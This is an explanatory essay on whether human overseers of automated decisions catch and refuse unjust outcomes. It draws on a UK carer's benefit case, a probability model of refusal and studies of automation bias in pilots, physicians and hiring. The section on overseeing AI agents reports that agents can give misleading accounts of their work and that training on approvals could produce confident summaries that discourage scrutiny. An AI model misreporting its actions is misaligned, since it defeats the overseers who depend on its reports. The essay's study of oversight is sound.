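# Whether human overseers of AI-driven decisions will refuse outcomes they judge unjust

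## What it takes for a person to refuse an automated decision

In human oversight, a person reviews what an automated system proposes and has the authority to accept or reject it. For example, judges receive computed estimates of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and benefits officers receive alerts that a claimant may owe money. The person reviewing is the overseer, and the score, ranking or proposed decision is the recommendation. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require this kind of oversight for systems they class as high-risk. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, part of the hope is that people will bring in ethical considerations that a system leaves out and will cope better with unusual cases. Much of the evidence on whether overseers do stop outcomes they judge unjust is indirect.

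Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week, illustrates what refusing a decision can involve. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week. The limit has since risen to £204 (Centre for Care, *Welfare rights advisers navigating the welfare benefits system*, 2026), but a carer who earns a penny too much still loses the whole week's payment. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) describes a woman who worked 15 hours a week at the minimum wage. The minimum wage rose by more than the earnings limit, which left her 15p a week over. By the time anyone found out, she had earned less than £5 above the limit in total and owed more than £2,000.

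Suppose her case reaches the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, as an automated alert. Payroll data from the tax authority trigger these alerts when a carer's pay passes the limit. Software discards some alerts and ranks the rest by how likely they are to change an award, regardless of how far the pay exceeded the limit. A caseworker takes the next alert in the queue and checks the claimant's earnings, now as far back as 2019. In this case, the pay data are right, he has applied the rule correctly, and the carer owes the money.

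The caseworker has reasonable grounds for confirming the debt. The earnings limit is a proxy for whether someone really spends 35 hours a week caring, and the department has a duty to recover public money it should not have paid. The caseworker may still think it absurd to charge someone £2,000 because of £5.

### Three kinds of override

An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whatever the reason. If the caseworker decides that the carer owes nothing, he may have corrected an error. Carers can deduct certain work costs from their earnings, such as a uniform they have to buy, and a deduction of 15p a week would bring this carer back to the limit. Or he may have let her off because he liked her, and would have charged a carer with a different accent or surname on the same facts. Or he may have accepted the figures but declined to charge the debt because he thought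 the result unjust. From here on, "refusal" means only this last kind of override.

The file will usually record the decision but little about the motive, so these cases look alike afterwards. They also overlap. A caseworker with no lawful ground for cancelling a debt could, in principle, find one by being generous about expenses, and the records would then show his refusal as a correction. People seldom recognise their own prejudice, so an officer who spares people like himself may sincerely believe that each of those debts was unjust. He differs from a principled refuser in how he treats other claimants in the same position, which no single file can show.

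DWP staff told Sayce that colleagues could reach very different decisions on expenses, and the department told one carer that the treatment of her pension contributions "depends who you get". Such variation could come from honest disagreement about what the rule means, from officers bending a rule they find too harsh, or from favouritism.

The relief a carer can get depends on whether the debt came from an error or from a harsh rule. In 2020 DWP issued guidance to its staff on averaging fluctuating earnings, which Sayce found was inconsistent with the regulations. Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review* reports that the department will review more than 200,000 cases and expects about 25,000 claimants to see debts fall, disappear or turn into refunds. A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) suggests that the review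 was still under way on 19 October 2026. The review corrects errors, so on the facts that Sayce gives, it would do nothing for the carer whose steady wage was 15p too high, because averaging a steady wage changes nothing. Relief from the rule itself has come through politics. Lanyon's *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* reports the government's announcement that a taper will replace the all-or-nothing limit from 2030–31.

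### Four steps and their product

For a refusal to protect anyone, four things have to happen in turn.

The overseer has to *notice* what the recommendation will do and which facts make it objectionable. Many carers also receive Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. A carer who loses Carer's Allowance for some weeks should normally have had more Universal Credit for those weeks, which may offset much of her debt. But few staff in the Carer's Allowance unit can open Universal Credit records.

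The overseer then has to *judge* the outcome unjust, and two people who notice the same fact can disagree about that. The Department for Work and Pensions often adds a £50 penalty to a debt when a carer has failed to report a change in earnings, but some carers have reported the change to the wrong part of the department. Sayce found that some staff took the misdirected report as a sign that the carer was hiding nothing, while others took it as proof that she knew she had something to report.

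Next, the overseer has to act, which means entering a different decision rather than just complaining about the recommended one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, lists many of the factors that affect this step: the overseer's authority, skill and willingness, and the effort, delay, expense and reputational damage involved in intervening.

Last, the refusal has to stand. DWP staff described cases in which one officer allowed an expense and a later review could disallow it again. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference. Their examples include a stop button that does not work and a workplace where the overseer's actions are ignored by default.

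These steps resemble the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: knowledge of the situation, the power to change something, self-control, and "fitting intentions" (roughly, wanting to avert the risk). Their conditions describe the person and the post, while the steps describe what happens in a particular case, so one can assign a probability to each step. The idea of fitting intentions is also harder to apply when the harm comes from the rule rather than a malfunction, because a caseworker may sincerely believe that his role is to apply the limit Parliament set and that wanting to do otherwise would be unfitting.

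Take only outcomes that are in fact unjust, by some standard fixed beforehand. The chance that an overseer's refusal stops one of them is

P(stopped) = P(notice) × P(judge | notice) × P(act | notice, judge) × P(stand | notice, judge, act)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly as long as a refusal needs all four steps.

In a hypothetical case, overseers notice 80% of unjust outcomes, judge 60% of those to be unjust, act on half of these judgements, and 70% of their refusals stand. Out of 1,000 unjust outcomes, they notice 800, judge 480 to be unjust, reject 240 and stop 168, or about 17%. The other 832 people still bear the outcome, although every step succeeds at least half the time. Training that made overseers notice every unjust outcome would raise the share stopped only to 21%. If all four steps were equally reliable, each would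 have to succeed about 84% of the time to stop half of the unjust outcomes.

When the probabilities are estimated from research, the conditions after the bar matter. An experimenter may give every participant a plainly unfair case and count how many object. This measures judgement among people who did not have to notice the problem themselves, and they may differ from the officers who would have spotted it in a long queue. Multiplying rates from separate studies therefore gives a rough estimate at best. The steps also affect one another. A caseworker who has seen two of his refusals reversed may stop entering them, and may eventually stop looking for problems.

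The product leaves out two things. The first is wrong refusals, in which the overseer rejects a just outcome. In the illustration, 500 of the 10,000 recommendations are unjust, and the overseer stops 84 of them. If he also blocks 2% of the 9,500 just ones, he adds 190 wrong refusals, more than twice the number of right ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm of a wrong refusal compares with the harm of an unjust outcome. It also depends on the standard of justice, since someone who thinks a sharp earnings limit is fair will count mercy towards the 15p carer as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that the European law warns only against automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation instead of weighing the evidence oneself. That could encourage providers to design systems whose overseers overcorrect, though the paper suggests that lawmakers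 may have chosen to accept some human error in return for human control. The worry about overcorrection has some merit, because organisations often adopt these systems expecting them to do better than the experts who then supervise them.

The other omission is whether reviewers fail on the same cases. An average of 17% could mean that every unjust outcome has a 17% chance of being refused, or that overseers always stop one recognisable sort of case and never stop the rest. If ten reviewers looked at each case independently and one refusal were enough, they would stop about 84% of unjust outcomes under the first reading. They would also block about 18% of just outcomes if each reviewer refused 2% of them. Under the second reading, they would still stop only 17% of unjust outcomes, however many reviewers there were. Real offices probably lie in between, but shared guidance pushes them towards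 the second. Caseworkers who all followed DWP's 2020 guidance would have gone wrong on the same claims, and a colleague's second look would have confirmed the mistake.

### Reading an agreement rate

Case files rarely record overseers' motives, so people who study oversight often use the override rate (the share of recommendations that overseers depart from), although it is a poor indicator of refusals.

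In 2022–23 DWP investigated about 50,000 earnings alerts, and 12,600 of them, a quarter, led it to detect or prevent an overpayment. An alert is only a prompt to look, not a recommendation to charge a debt, so the other 75% should not be counted as caseworkers overriding the system. Sayce gives ordinary reasons why so many alerts had no such result: often the carer had already reported the change, the department had already suspended payment, or expenses brought her earnings under the limit. None of these involves an objection to the rule. The closest thing to a formal refusal in this system is the waiver, by which DWP can write off a correct debt in exceptional circumstances. It did so for Carer's Allowance 11 times in the three years to 2024–25. In June 2025, just under 93,500 people owed money because of earnings over the limit.

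Even when refusals can be counted cleanly, the refusal rate depends on which cases are included. In Northern Ireland, the Department for Communities may recover Universal Credit that it overpaid through its own mistake, and claimants may ask it to waive the debt. *Official Error and Waiver Statistics 2024/25* (Law Centre NI, 2025) reports that the department granted 135 of 190 waiver requests about Universal Credit overpayments (71%), but waived only 0.4% of official-error overpayments. The two rates differ so much because very few people with such a debt request a waiver.

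A high agreement rate is just as hard to interpret. Two offices could each handle 10,000 recommendations and accept 98% of them. In the first, 200 recommendations are unjust and the staff refuse all of them. In the second, 2,000 are unjust and the staff refuse only 200, so 1,800 unjust outcomes go through. Simple obedience may not be the reason, since some of the staff may have noticed nothing and others may have objected privately and expected a supervisor to reverse the outcomes. In a third office, agreement might be high because managers adjusted the system until it proposed only what the staff would accept.

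To tell such offices apart, somebody has to establish independently which outcomes were unjust, including in cases where the overseer agreed. Ordinary logs do not help much. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question about logging and tracing overrides in its AI Act compliance checklist for employers, but a log of overrides omits every silent agreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. Written reasons would still not establish motive, because an officer who acts from prejudice, or disguises a refusal as a correction, will write down an acceptable reason.

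### The juror as a comparison

Jurors in criminal trials are the best-studied people with a protected power to refuse. They can acquit a defendant they believe is guilty under the law, which is known as jury nullification. In the United States, the prosecution cannot appeal the acquittal, and the jurors do not have to explain it. Here too, motives are hard to determine, because a not-guilty verdict may reflect doubt about the evidence, an objection to the law or its penalty, or sympathy for a defendant of the jurors' own race.

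An employed reviewer's position differs from a juror's at nearly every step. Opposing lawyers spend days showing jurors what to notice, while a caseworker has a screen and a queue of cases. Jurors deliberate in a group, usually on one case, and have no manager, targets or promotion to lose. They also receive no automated recommendation. Their acquittal is final, so the last factor in the product, the chance that a refusal stands, is close to one. This protection covers only acquittals, since a judge can set aside a conviction. Jury research is therefore most informative about how people judge and act when they can be confident that a merciful refusal will stand, and much less informative about whether a tired official will notice one bad recommendation among many good ones.

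## Whether reviewers notice a bad outcome

An official with a long queue of cases may let an unjust outcome through because he doesn't notice the injustice. Most research on noticing comes from cockpits and clinics, where people agree on what counts as a problem, such as a gauge in the red or a heart murmur. An injustice that follows from a correctly applied rule is probably harder to spot, since nothing on the screen contradicts the recommendation.

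### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A Carer's Allowance caseworker would make this error if he overlooked a deductible expense that an automated alert did not mention. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The caseworker would make this error if he treated the alert as proof of a debt when the payslips on file showed none.

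The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when a gauge or the map required a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail and told everyone that the instruments were always right. The aid gave no instruction for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

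Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, or 41%, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

These students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. Distrusting a system is evidently not enough to make people check it. Skitka suggests that people who made errors of commission may not have looked at the instruments, or may have looked but given the aid more weight. Only the first is a failure to notice, and counting wrong responses cannot show which one happened.

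Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it. But they caught only 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without the aid caught 97% of those events. An organisation that cares about its total number of errors might accept this, but it is worse for the people whose cases the system gets wrong, because they are the ones who need the human check.

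Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire warning. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not justify doing so.

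*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the existing research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. The paper's explanation centres on attention. Complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, appears when other tasks compete for their attention.

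This helps to explain why people check less as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 cases a day. If the system is wrong in one case out of ten, careful checking turns up about five errors a day. If it is wrong in one case out of a thousand, an error comes up on average once every 20 working days. On nearly all of those days, he could skip the checks and spend the time on other work without missing an error.

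Attention can lapse much faster than that. The Parliament Magazine recounts the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The same article notes that operators of other self-driving cars have intervened in time, so inattention is a tendency that people sometimes overcome.

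### Physicians with a failing AI

Reviewers who relax when a system is reliable may not become alert again when it starts to fail. A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians, who classified heart sounds with help from an AI. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

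In the last block the AI was wrong every time, and the physicians overrode it in more than half of the cases. Yet only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Apparently a reviewer can correct many separate errors without realising that the system has broken down. Such a reviewer has no reason to report a fault or recheck the cases he approved earlier.

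One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer (cognitive forcing). This group did no better overall, although settling on an answer first ought to make someone harder to mislead. In the last block it scored 52%, against 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, chance may account for some of that gap. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block. If this made the sounds harder to classify unaided, judging first would have offered little protection, and part of the fall in accuracy would not have come from reliance on the AI.

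The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Neely also notes that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a gradual failure should be harder to notice than a sudden one.

Physicians also miss many errors when the system's overall reliability does not change. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They were about as likely to miss something the draft left out as something it got wrong.

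Many public systems routinely show the recommendation first. RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, shows staff its assessment with two buttons, one to confirm it and one to modify it. Staff agree with the assessment 96.8% of the time. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* raises the possibility that this sequence encourages agreement, because staff start from the system's assessment and never have to state their own.

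### Large errors and small corrections

An organisation might tolerate reviewers who miss small errors as long as they catch the big ones. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people review this way. Its 292 participants, recruited in Switzerland and just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Each participant saw 20 short student profiles, with details such as favourite subject, family background and career plans. Every profile came with a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentile points.

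The researchers assigned 108 participants to a group that had to accept the recommendation as it stood. The other 184 could change it before submitting it. Participants earned more money for accurate predictions, but they didn't learn during the experiment how well they were doing.

The participants who could make changes did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply approving every recommendation. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points from the student's true rank, compared with 17.4 for the unaltered recommendations. Even so, they were more confident in their predictions than the group that could change nothing. Participants showed automation bias in the size of their changes. They were equally likely to adjust a recommendation from either source, but they adjusted the model's by less.

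Sele and Chugunova then looked separately at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 points off. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. Their changes averaged 9.6 points for the worst recommendations and 11.3 for the rest.

The small difference between 60% and 64% may reflect a lack of information rather than carelessness. A recommendation was badly wrong when a student had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, but participants saw only the profile, so they could not tell which students were exceptions. A caseworker who sees only the system's data is in much the same position, though one who can phone the claimant may learn something missing from that data. The participants were not experts, but Sele and Chugunova suspect that experts would have relied less on the recommendations and so done worse.

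### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer who objects more often will catch more unjust outcomes even if he is no better at recognising them. A fair comparison of reviewers therefore has to consider both how well they tell unjust cases from just ones and how readily they object. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

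In the theory, each case gives the reviewer some impression of how unjust it is. Unjust cases give a stronger impression on average than just ones, but some just outcomes look bad and some unjust ones look ordinary. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The threshold, which Langer and colleagues call response bias, is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer objects. A reviewer with a lower threshold stops more unjust outcomes but also wrongly refuses more just ones.

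In the standard version, both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, and sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of unjust outcomes the reviewer refuses, and F is the share of just outcomes he refuses. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

A reviewer might see 1,000 cases, 10 of them unjust, and refuse every outcome that looks unjust to him. If he refuses 60% of the unjust outcomes and 5% of the others, he makes 6 right refusals and about 50 wrong ones, so nearly nine out of ten of his refusals are mistakes. His sensitivity (d′) is z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9.

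His manager now tells him to cut his wrong refusals to 1%. If his sensitivity stays the same, z(H) must equal 1.9 + z(0.01), which is 1.9 − 2.33, or −0.43, so he stops 33% of unjust outcomes. He now makes about 10 wrong refusals and 3 right ones. The department avoids 40 wrong refusals but lets through between two and three more unjust outcomes, which is roughly 15 wrong refusals avoided for each extra unjust outcome. This is an improvement only if an unjust outcome does less than about 15 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. To cut wrong refusals to 1% and still stop 60% of unjust outcomes, he would need a sensitivity of about 2.6, perhaps through better information or more time.

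The 33% figure depends on the bell curves, which real cases may not follow. The trade-off would remain even if they didn't, because a stricter threshold cannot increase the number of unjust outcomes the reviewer stops as long as his ability to tell the cases apart is unchanged.

The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no useful sensitivity to large errors. They intervened on 60% of the predictions with large errors (H) and 64% of the others (F), so d′ was slightly below zero. This comparison is a little unfair to them, since their task was to improve every prediction and many of the smaller errors also deserved correction. But asking them to intervene more often would not have helped them identify the worst predictions.

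The researchers in the heart-sound trial knew the right answer. But as Langer and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before applying the theory to unfair outputs. If a reviewer confirms the debt of the carer who earned 15p too much, that decision is a miss under one standard and correct under another.

Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, dealt with this by teaching participants a rule for which employees deserved a pay rise. Participants then saw a series of decisions, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged those they suspected of bias. A decision broke the rule if it denied a deserved rise or granted an undeserved one. The harm a decision caused had a large effect on the threshold for suspecting bias but only a small effect on sensitivity. People more readily suspected decisions that hurt someone,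 but they were not much better at telling which of those decisions were wrong.

A reviewer who believes that errors are rare will also want stronger evidence before objecting, so a very reliable system may receive fewer objections even from someone who is paying full attention. Inattention is a separate problem. The students in Skitka's experiment missed gauges that were plainly in the red, which a high threshold for objecting hardly explains. In an office, where the evidence is usually less clear, inattention and a high threshold may occur together.

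### Seconds per case

Reviewers' sensitivity to bad outcomes also depends on how long they have with each case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists too little time as an obstacle to detecting problems, along with poorly designed interfaces and inadequate motivation and training.

In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica that the American health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that, because the review takes place after treatment, nobody is refused care.

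The second case comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, writing in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, described an Israeli army system called Lavender, which he said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

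The two organisations dispute what their reviewers' role was, and outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. But if the reported times are right, the reviewers could have noticed very little. A doctor who never opens the file cannot tell a justified denial from an unjustified one, so his sensitivity is close to zero. Even if he refused 5% of the denials at random, he would stop only 5% of the unjustified ones. An officer who checks only whether the target is a man can catch the error when the system has marked a woman, but not when it has marked the wrong man.

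A short average review time can include some careful reviews, since a reviewer might pass obvious cases instantly and spend several minutes on doubtful ones, but an average of 1.2 seconds leaves almost no room for this. If one case in a hundred had received two minutes, those cases alone would have used up the whole average. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

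### Whether overseeing AI agents erodes the skill to do it

In the cases so far, the reviewer checks a single output. AI agents carry out a task in many steps, choosing tools and taking actions, and they often ask the user to approve a step before going on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work of overseeing an agent gradually damages the abilities it depends on.

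They argue that an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages faster than a person can read them. The user, busy with his own work, approves one request after another and stops paying close attention. Software developers call this approval fatigue. Developers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they did, so an overseer who reads only the summary may see no sign of the problem.

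Reviewers may also lack the skill to notice a bad outcome. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency in which they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who lose skills, vigilance and critical thinking after extended use of automated systems. They fear that training the AI could make this worse. If developers count each approval as a success, a tired user who approves whatever reads smoothly will train the system to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

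Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but argue that an explanation is useful only to someone who still has the attention and knowledge to question it, and that no interface can make up for hours of continuous approvals. A further objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that systems trained on users' preferences reproduce the users' lapses.

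Decades of automation research support the argument about fatigue. The evidence that people who oversee agents suffer a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Some of it is developers' own accounts of feeling bored and distant from their code. Some is an early finding that people who used a language model to write essays showed reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay differs from reviewing someone else's decision. A direct test would measure how many planted errors the same overseers catch before and after a year of working with agents.

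Newcomers may face a greater risk than experts because they might never acquire the skill. If an agent gathered the payslips, applied the rules and drafted the decision in every Carer's Allowance case, a new caseworker could spend years approving awards without working one out himself. He would have little chance of noticing if the agent left out the cost of a uniform.

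## Whether reviewers judge the outcome independently of the machine

A reviewer who has noticed what a recommendation will do still has to decide whether the result is fair, usually after seeing the system's answer. His agreement with that answer doesn't show that it influenced him. A caseworker who confirms the debt of the carer who earned 15p too much may have concluded after careful thought that the limit should apply. Researchers test for influence by varying the recommendation at random. If people treat similar candidates differently depending on what the system proposed, the recommendation has affected their judgement.

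Most of these experiments concern discrimination, partly because it is easy to test. Researchers can build a system that favours one group, then check whether the reviewers' choices come to favour that group too. With this method, researchers observe the reviewers' choices but have to infer what the reviewers think is fair.

### A warning that the system discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

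For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) wanted real applicants, so they first recruited 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In one, people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The team had first tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, but couldn't protect both characteristics at once.

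Each of the 1,411 professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Recruiters earned money for each sum their recruit got right, and bankers received what their borrower repaid.

The researchers told participants with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told participants with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination. Both groups saw which characteristics their system favoured, and both knew they were free to ignore its grades.

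The warned group followed the AI as often as the reassured group, and neither followed it closely. When one applicant's grade was two levels higher than the other's, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the grades.

This influence was weak, but it changed which applicants were disadvantaged. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women and against Italian applicants.

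So participants often overrode the system, but this didn't protect the people it disfavoured. If they had been rejecting recommendations because they thought them discriminatory, they would have rejected mainly the grades that gender or nationality had changed, and the bias would have shrunk. An employer who looked only at the override rate would have thought the participants were judging independently.

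The two groups relied on the AI equally, but the warning may still have had an effect. The generic models were more accurate in the researchers' tests (about 91% against 85%), although those tests may have overstated how well all the models worked. Participants who were paid for good choices may have guessed that a system with more information would predict better, and the warning may have offset this. A group that used the generic AI without a warning would have shown whether it did.

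The payment scheme also offered no reward for being fair, and a participant who refused to let gender count could expect to lose money. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described a similar priority at work, where they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises them as often putting company interests before fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A reviewer who judges a recommendation by their employer's standard may see nothing wrong with it, so some of what looks like deference to a machine could be deference to the firm. However, the interviewees were volunteers, and 13 people are too few to show how common the attitude is.

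The stakes were also small. Participants decided who would receive a few euros for doing sums, and a recruiter who would defend a woman's claim to a real job might not bother over so little money. But the researchers screened out 985 people who failed questions about the instructions, so those who remained probably understood the warning better than busy staff would understand a notice in a software manual.

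### The reviewer's own preferences

Before seeing any recommendation, the professionals said how much each characteristic mattered to them and which kind of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their later choices, and the professionals followed the generic AI more often when it favoured the same people they did.

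Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes and disregarding advice that doesn't. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied it in public-sector decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues cite their work among several studies of people who rely on AI selectively, and warn that a biased recommendation can make a prejudice seem objectively supported.

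Selective adherence would make human review least effective where people most need it. Suppose a system wrongly marks some immigrants and some citizens as fraudsters. A caseworker who distrusts immigrants would question the errors about citizens but confirm those about immigrants. His supervisor might still see him as an active reviewer because he catches mistakes every week.

But higher agreement among like-minded reviewers doesn't by itself establish selective adherence. One recruiter, for example, might prefer men and, deciding alone, choose the man over a similarly qualified woman 60% of the time, while another prefers women and chooses the man 40% of the time. If a system recommends the man and this raises both figures by five percentage points, to 65% and 45%, the first recruiter agrees with the system far more often, but it has influenced both equally. If the recommendation had instead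 moved the first recruiter by ten points and the second by none, that would be selective adherence in a stricter sense, because the recruiters' beliefs would determine how much weight they gave the advice.

The Joint Research Centre's results fit the equal-influence pattern. The professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. They seem to have added the system's bias to their own, so the two could partly cancel when they pointed in opposite directions. But nothing suggests that they used their own sense of fairness to filter the advice.

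The same result bears on a less obvious worry, which Gaudeul and colleagues take from the economist T. A. Khan, that a perfectly fair AI might make a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more effectively. In their example, a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but the employer will hire the man unless the woman is at least two points better. An accurate AI shows him that the gap is one point, so he hires the man. Without the AI he has to guess, and his mistakes sometimes offset his prejudice. If he estimates the woman at 8 and the man at 5, for example, he hires her.

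The experiment found no sign of this, since preferences influenced decisions no more with the AI than without it. But participants ignored so much of the AI's advice that its accuracy could hardly have sharpened their discrimination. Studying a workforce that trusted the AI more would be a better test.

A recommendation could also change the reviewer's standard of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues mention research by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, among others, into whether advice from AI can corrupt people's morals, for example by getting them to adopt its amoral reasoning. Gaudeul and colleagues' own analysis cannot detect such a change because it uses preferences that participants stated before they saw any advice. In an office, the change would be harder to spot than simple deference, because the reviewer would sincerely think the outcome fair and would tell an auditor so.

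### Résumés with little to choose between them

People followed biased recommendations much more closely in an American hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested human review of AI recommendations with 528 online participants, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they don't reject applicants without such a review.

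Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. Names and affiliations, such as a post in a Black student association, signalled their race. The researchers had checked beforehand that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate plainly lacked the qualifications and was included to catch inattentive participants and disguise the study's purpose. The researchers told participants only that the study was testing whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time.

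They did this four times, the first time without AI. In the other three rounds, which came in random order, a simulated AI gave balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias came from tests of three real language models on résumés. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates of one group and neither of the other.

A participant who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded how often the White candidates were in the majority. For high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst, the results were:

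| Recommendation | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 26% | 25% |
| Severely pro-non-White | 0% | 9% |

For low-status jobs participants also went along with severe bias in either direction, about 85% of the time.

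The 90% figure measures how often the favoured group had the majority, not the share of disfavoured candidates who lost an interview. Without any bias, each qualified candidate would have a 75% chance of being among the three chosen. When participants put White candidates in the majority 90% of the time, a White candidate's chance rises to about 95% and a non-White candidate's falls to about 55%, which is a large gap between equally qualified people.

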